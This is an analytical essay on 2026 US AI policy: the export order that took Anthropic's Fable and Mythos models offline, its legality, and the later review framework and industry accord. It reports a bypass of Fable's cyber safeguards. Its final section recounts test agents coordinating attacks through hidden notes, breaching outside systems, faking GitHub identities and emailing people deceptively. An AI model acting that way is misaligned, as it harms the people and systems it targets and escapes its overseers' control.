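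Europe is the usual example of regulation gone wrong. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the US, accept that heavy rules can freeze a fast-moving field. They also accept that Europe has hardly any frontier developers, but they partly blame a lack of venture capital. The EU's AI Act can't have caused this by itself, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American and Chinese companies were already far ahead.

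Andreessen Horowitz offered better evidence that rules can delay releases when it noted in 2024 that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the EU. But Apple was objecting to a European competition law, not to safety rules, and both companies kept developing the products for other markets.

The earlier estimate of how fast the frontier moves allows a rough calculation for rules that use up compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 8 to 14 a year, and a law made a developer spend 5 per cent of its compute on extra safety tests, the developer would fall behind by:

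ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.019 years, or 7 days

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.025 years, or 9 days

At 20 per cent, the delay would be 31 to 39 days. These estimates are generous for laws that mostly require documents, reports and audits. The calculation leaves out the time of senior researchers, who are scarcer than lawyers, and any period when a company must hold back a finished model. A long required wait before release could delay a company far more than the tests themselves, so the China argument is stronger against licensing than against disclosure.

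SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. American models improved very quickly in that time, and Chinese ones are still months behind, so the law can't have slowed American developers much, though it may have slowed them a little. But SB 53 mostly copied existing practice, so the Illinois audits will be a better test of whether rules slow developers down. If companies record when they finish training each model and when they release it, researchers could compare the interval before and after the audits begin, and check whether it grows more for developers that had no outside auditor before.

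## Why did the US government use export law against Anthropic in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order to Anthropic under export control law, which it had applied to AI mainly by restricting chips. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer in the world from its two most advanced models. The administration usually complained that AI rules would slow American developers down, though no state law had caused a similar cutoff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that the models would reach Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but his order applied equally to Britain, Japan and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

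### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable went on general sale with safeguards meant to block that kind of work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted cyber defenders.

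On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

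The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it disabled the models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick wrote that more than 100 American institutions could access Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He left the limits on Fable in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both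 models, and Fable returned on 1 July. Customers had used Fable for three days before the order and then lost access for nearly three weeks.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

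### How serious was the bypass?

The bypass is the best documented reason for the order. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited it publicly the next day, and Anthropic accepts that the order came after officials learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company's first statement mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known.

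Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how much the bypass mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that it made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had tried the same task on other models and that at least eight could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, a Chinese spy agency could have got everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

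Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the results. Its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities Amazon described were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

Officials could have accepted all this and still worried, because a technique that gets a harmless answer past a filter may also get a harmful one past it. Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable's filter too dangerous for general use without one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

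Anthropic answered that it sets the filter to make Fable refuse many requests that are almost certainly harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past it still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It classed Amazon's technique as one such minor bypass. A "universal" bypass would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable, despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, outside firms and the American and British governments. That is a good reply to the claim that Fable had become a weapon, but it leaves open whether someone could have extended Amazon's technique to more dangerous requests.

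Amazon had little reason to exaggerate, because it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, but Amazon has not said whether it ran the tests at the government's request.

### The suspicion about China

The evidence of a Chinese connection is much weaker. Albergotti (2026) reported on 13 June, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He relied on one source and could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. According to Nolan's summary, the group used the bypass that Amazon found, but Albergotti did not report this. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned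 Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

Two days later the Washington Post published a more modest version, which The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get early access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that it had also given access to about 50 others, and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person familiar with Anthropic told the Post that Anthropic had immediately revoked the telecoms company's access.

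These are probably two accounts of the same event. By 26 June Semafor, which had published Albergotti's report, was describing the American concern as being about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly the Korean company. If so, there may have been no Chinese intrusion. Anthropic had let in a company from an allied country, and officials distrusted its links to China. South Korea's three big telecom operators all deny involvement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story relies on anonymous sources.

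Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying the models. But he had to find such a risk to use one of the powers he cited, and he gave no facts to support the finding. The letter is therefore good evidence of the legal ground he chose, but not that anyone in China had used Mythos.

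### Did Anthropic refuse to hold the model back?

According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then. These accounts could both be accurate if officials spent Friday arguing about the bypass as a product fault and only called it a security threat at the end.

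The claim that Anthropic refused to delay the release is less certain, because it rests on one unnamed official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The same official said the bypass had caused the alarm. Jassy did not raise the bypass until two days after Fable went on sale, so the official may have meant a request to withdraw Fable. If there was an earlier request, it must have concerned something else, perhaps the disputed partner list. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable beforehand and had approved its release.

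Some critics suspected that the order was revenge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Sacks denied any connection, and the government lifted the order within three weeks, which is hard to explain if the aim was to punish Anthropic. The dispute may still have made officials less willing to believe Amodei's claim that the bypass was minor.

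### Was this containment of China?

The order would have been an odd way to contain China. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the people who lost lawful access were mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries. The Diffusion Rule had exempted 18 allies from most of its limits, and Lutnick could have done the same. When he first relaxed the order, he exempted American institutions but not allied governments.

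A worldwide shutdown stops Chinese users who use false accounts, but the bar on foreigners that Lutnick had asked for would have done little to stop them unless Anthropic had checked everyone's identity.

The terms for lifting the order are better evidence of what the government wanted. Anthropic got Fable back by improving a filter that applies to users everywhere, and its account of the agreement mentions no new checks on Chinese customers. An official had also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. That reasoning fits an effort to keep a hacking tool from criminals and spies of any nationality. A delay of a few weeks would do little to hold back Chinese AI, and it hit American developers' customers hardest.

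The June order also contrasted with chip policy. By the end of May, BIS had cleared Alibaba to buy advanced AI chips, yet under the order a Canadian programmer needed a licence to use Fable. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" for this reason. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, complained that the agency that stopped Fable was letting China buy high-end chips in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

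A government could try to defend both decisions by arguing that a model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as it becomes available, whereas a buyer needs months to turn chips into a model. Officials also believed that China would otherwise buy chips from Huawei. This defence depends on the immediate danger of hacking, so it gives no reason to think that the June order was part of a plan to preserve the American lead.

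### The two legal powers

Lutnick acted through an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and often followed them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This time the department restricted a product that had been free of export controls, and the restriction applied to all foreigners worldwide.

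One of the powers Lutnick cited is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Officials identify these technologies through a process that must include a public comment period, and the commerce secretary then sets controls on them. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

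The statute therefore allows letters like Lutnick's, but apparently only for technology that has been through the process. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed it and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models have the same abilities and who decides when access can resume. One signatory, Jay Obernolte, had just proposed to stop states from regulating how developers build models. A defender of Lutnick's order could reply that an interim control is of little use if officials have to wait for public comments before imposing it.

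The other power is in the export regulations. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence if the seller knows an item is intended for military intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia or Venezuela. It also lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of such use. Freifeld reported that Lutnick's letter used this phrase.

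The law firm Mayer Brown, in a note on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government's best argument is that someone in Toronto can lend an account to someone in Beijing, or pass on the models' answers. However, the same argument would justify a worldwide licence for almost any online service that a foreign army might find useful.

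### Is an answer from a model an export?

Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order also depends on whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives only the answer, not the weights or source code.

BIS had long advised that remote access of this kind is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code. It gave this advice in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate such access.

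Defenders of the order have three possible replies.

If a rival can distill Fable, meaning train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, then giving it access eventually amounts to giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese developers support this argument. But the essay objects that for ordinary programs, the deemed-export rule covers only source code, not the version that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from that version to the source code. BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. Distillation seems at least as laborious as working backwards from a program, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy.

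One theory is that the models' answers count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing instructions for a cyberattack might meet that definition, since the regulations cover some hacking tools. This is the most promising theory because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers. To block all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous ones from harmless ones such as recipes or translations, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick's letter also restricted the two models by name without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

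A control on the weights has the strongest legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. But it would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them.

Anthropic could also invoke the regulations' exemption for software that its maker has already made widely available to the public, a defence the Harvard essay describes as plausible. The government's claim that access is an export depends on customers receiving the technology when they use Fable. But if they do receive it, Anthropic had already released it widely before Lutnick wrote. Officials could answer that Anthropic never made Fable available without restrictions, since it shuts out whole countries. The exemption would not cover Mythos, which only selected organisations could use.

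BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 does not settle whether the government had authority for the order, because the rule attaches the licence to chips. Chips are physical goods that somebody ships or transfers, whereas Fable stayed on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before Bloomberg published the letter, found the government's authority plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". That assessment seems right for ordinary customers, though the government has a stronger case regarding Anthropic's own staff.

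### How the order reached foreign employees

Under the deemed-export rule, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give Fable's weights to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. The law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a Canadian with a green card could have kept working. News reports that only American citizens could keep using the models were slightly wrong.

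Rozenshtein warned that the order could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards, and that a lasting rule like it would make it very hard for American developers to hire from abroad. Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks.

The order raised the same problem for Anthropic's customers. A bank in New York, for example, might have built an internal tool that automatically forwards staff questions to Fable. To comply, the bank would have had to know which employees and contractors were foreign and block their requests to the model, including those sent through other software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their systems for such connections. Anthropic spared its customers this work by shutting the models down for everyone,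 but this also removed access for many people the order did not cover.

One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued to overturn the order, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the law protects Fable's answers as informational material. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That claim is hard to believe in full, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was no longer an order to overturn.

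### Cyber defenders and allies

The shutdown also took Mythos from people who were using it to protect computer systems. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Some of the signatories' companies had a commercial interest in the model's return, but defenders had lost a useful tool, while hackers with another good model could keep looking for flaws.

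Allied governments had begun to rely on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Japan, which had planned to use the models in its cyber defences, stepped up its contacts with OpenAI and Google. Foreign defenders had to wait longer than American ones for access to Mythos. On 30 June, when Fable was about to return for consumers everywhere, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

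A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system their staff depended on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic disable an AI system that America's allies depended on.

European politicians drew the same lesson. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, Al Carns, a member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was shut off. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain for putting AI safety rules ahead of building its own capacity. They spoke as if Europe already depended on what it had lost, which was truer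 of Mythos than of Fable, a consumer product that had been out for three days.

The episode gave Chinese developers of open-weight models a strong selling point, because Washington can't switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded. Anthropic and the administration both want the world to build on American AI, and every ally that moves to a Chinese open-weight model weakens that policy. Japan first turned to two other American companies, which Washington could restrict in the same way. This suggests that allies won't move to Chinese models quickly.

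Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could also discourage AI laboratories from telling officials what their models can do. Amazon's warning about a product it helped to finance and sell led to a worldwide shutdown within two days, so the next company to find a flaw might tell the developer but not the government.

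## How has the same reasoning produced new duties for US developers?

To keep the best American AI models from China, US officials need to know which models are coming, who will be able to use them and how well their developers protect them. Much of this argument came from American companies themselves. OpenAI called frontier AI a strategic asset, and Anthropic argued that a long enough lead would let democracies set the rules for the technology. Officials who take these claims seriously are unlikely to let the company that built such a model decide on its own whether to release it.

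Still, most of the duties that developers took on in 2026 followed from what new models could do to computer systems and, later, from what some models did without being told to. Worry about China did more to keep those duties light than to create them.

### From agreed tests to the June order

The Trump administration was testing models before it issued any order. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began in 2023 as President Biden's AI Safety Institute. When the administration renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's work hardly changed. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when the three companies agreed to give it their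 models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024.

The Trump administration set out to free AI from government constraints, but officials wanted more control once they learned how good Anthropic's Mythos was at finding software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this "sea change" to Mythos and similar models.

A first draft of the order invited companies to give the government access up to 90 days before a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". He had reportedly heard from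 his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

A 90-day wait before a model's release is 42 per cent of the average seven-month American lead over China, and a 30-day wait is 14 per cent. Both figures overstate how much of the lead would be lost, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one, and Chinese developers can't train on the current model's answers until it is released.

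### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The director makes this decision, the main one in the order, after consulting other officials and based on a classified test of a model's cyber abilities.

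The order then offers developers a voluntary process in which they can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order also covers cyber defence. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Department of Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

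The order does not name China. It comes closest in a passage about protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the aims as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The cybersecurity aim is not specific to China, since a hospital needs the same fixes whether the attacker is a Chinese spy or a criminal gang.

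Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Daily, Halse and colleagues note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. But the disclaimer covers only that section of the order and doesn't limit any powers officials have under other laws. Ten days later, Lutnick used one of those laws, on exports, against Anthropic.

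### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the cyber test but not the framework. A White House official said the government didn't have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

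People who attended or heard about the 4 August briefing described some of the framework's contents. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by the company's own employees.

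The security measures fit the idea of a model as a strategic asset because they restrict the developer's own staff, which would be unnecessary if the only worry were a faulty product rather than spies or thieves. The limits might also prevent some accidents by reducing internal use of a powerful model for a few weeks.

The framework does little about Chinese models because it leaves out open-weight models, including the ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that come closest to the American frontier. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Even if the framework covered their models, Chinese developers would have no reason to volunteer. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. That would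 affect American developers of open models far more than Chinese ones.

Nvidia had an interest in the exclusion because open models create demand for chips among customers who would otherwise rent a closed model. Jensen Huang argues for open models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that he met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing and that Nvidia employees took part in the meetings. This shows that Nvidia had access, but it doesn't show that Nvidia got the exclusion written.

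The secrecy united groups that usually disagree about regulation. In September the libertarian Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen were among the signers of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also told Trump that public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China, so by then both supporters of more open oversight and opponents of any oversight were using the China argument.

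Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review. But they could safely tell a small developer who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how to appeal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in September one person briefed on the framework said the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean".

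### Did voluntary review become licensing?

OpenAI released its next model first to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Developers had limited early access before, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and they have their own reasons to start with customers they trust, but telling officials who those customers were was new. Sharing a list doesn't amount to asking permission unless officials can remove names from it. Even so, Anthropic's dispute with the White House over about 50 partners it had not named gives any developer a strong reason to share one.

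Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is milder, describing the order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further, arguing that the action against Anthropic created the worst kind of licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

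These critics are right that the government can punish companies that refuse its review. Lutnick has already used an export letter to force a model off the market, and a company may also depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to sell to particular customers. Few companies would therefore want to refuse, even though the review is nominally voluntary.

But developers face a less orderly system than the word "licensing" suggests. Applicants for a licence normally know what they must do to get it, and holders who comply are protected. Anthropic had reportedly received approval for Fable, yet officials acted against it within days of its release. A developer that takes part in the review therefore gives up some control with no assurance that it can sell the model afterwards.

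Participation also remains uneven. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that officials left out of the August briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Under a licensing system, these companies would have to apply before releasing a covered model. The arrangement is better described as voluntary in law but hard to refuse for the few companies Washington watches most closely.

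### What Anthropic had asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, and the company proposed a policy called the Advanced AI Framework. Transformer notes that Anthropic had also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The June order required less than Amodei wanted because developers don't have to submit their models. The export directive went further by removing a model that had already been through testing.

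Anthropic would gain from mandatory tests in some ways. It already spends heavily on testing, so a general rule would impose that cost on competitors that spend less, and small developers would find a fixed cost harder to bear. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors prefer a known procedure to a sudden order. But a failed test could stop it from selling its most valuable product.

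Critics charge that companies like Anthropic brought the government's intervention on themselves. The companies had told Washington for years that a few months' lead in AI could decide the balance of military power, and had asked it to control who gets chips and models. If a model matters that much, its owner can't easily claim that releasing it is a private decision. Froman thinks it is settled that the government, not the companies, will decide from now on which models are too dangerous.

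The companies can reply that they asked for published standards, applied equally, not secret thresholds and letters to one firm. In Anthropic's case, that is a fair description of the difference. A law could include protections that the June directive lacked, by specifying what a tester must look for, letting a company challenge the result and preventing officials from punishing a critic.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the companies' political judgement. Both had strengthened the case for urgent government action when Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law that might have restrained it. A government that came to share their alarm would therefore use the powers it already had. The reply defends OpenAI less well than Anthropic, because in 2025 OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership rather than binding standards.

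### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It fits on one page. Each company committed itself to:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
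- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it "a start". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

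The four commitments refer to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to making sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They don't mention China, exports or foreign users. Unintended hacking is a safety problem in the strict sense, since the model acts against its developer's wishes. The June order dealt mainly with people who might use a model for an attack.

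The wording matches the events of the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

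Public opinion probably mattered too. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and many communities were fighting new data centres. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions growing calls for regulation, and contrasts the accord's self-policing with the government review Trump had ordered in June. This pressure is hard to separate from the incidents, which gave people a reason to worry. But the public ceremony and one-page promise suggest that Trump wanted to reassure voters as well as improve the companies' controls.

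For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December officials met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
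| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The December date is only for hiring an auditor. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, so the standards might be easy to meet. Illinois had already passed a law requiring third-party audits, and the accord may add little for developers covered by that law except an earlier start.

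The promises could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a firm that advertises safety controls it doesn't have would risk such action. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check and enforce compliance. The task force should deliver its report around the start of February 2027.

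### How much regulation will Trump accept?

Trump's public position on AI kept shifting during the autumn. He had repeatedly dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and he gave the new task force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

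Taken literally, the November condition would allow quite strict rules. By the earlier estimate, even a law that made a developer spend a fifth of its compute on safety tests would delay it by little more than a month, and it would still be ahead of China. So if Trump rejects all robust regulation, fear of China can't be the whole reason. He also objects to bureaucracy, listens to advisers such as Sacks who share that view, and has made American success in AI part of his political record. The two remarks are consistent only if he uses "guardrails" to mean commitments like the accord, which companies can make without a law.

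Kupor made the usual China argument, saying that there was no "magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing if America slowed down. That is an argument against a general slowdown, and he also supported outside audits. An administration can evidently believe it is in a race with China and still ask companies for checks that take little time.

### Which concern explains which duty?

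One way to judge the motive for a duty is to ask whether officials would have wanted it if China had no AI industry.

| Duty | Best explanation | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government review before release | Cyber risk, after Mythos | Limited: other states and criminals also hack, though worry about the American lead probably helped to shorten the review |
| Secure storage, access logs and agreed partners | Fear of theft and misuse | Substantial, but Russia would justify the same precautions |
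| Safety teams, auditors and board committees | Incidents with the companies' own models, and public pressure | Almost none in the duties; the race helps to explain why they are voluntary |
| Customer checks for foreign data centres under the November rule | Keeping compute from Chinese companies | Nearly the whole reason |

The last duty falls on companies that supply and operate data centres, which include only some developers. It is the only one of the four with clear legal force, and its aim is to keep compute from China. Washington has relied on promises to make American models safe.

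### Harms that don't need a foreigner

A rule that keeps models from foreigners doesn't stop an American from using a model to attack a hospital. Trump's June order addresses that threat separately by telling prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes involving AI. But prosecution comes after the damage, and it can't deter a model that acts without instructions.

The breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows how early such harm can start. OpenAI researchers traced it to the beginning of May, according to Nolan. Agents working on security tests of an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided the work. No foreign user took part, and the model was not close to a release that would have triggered a review.

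In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The models invented identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained real projects. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off safeguards, so ordinary customers would see this less often. Weeks earlier, Washington had been arguing with Anthropic about which people could safely use Mythos 5, but checking users' nationality would not have prevented any of these actions.

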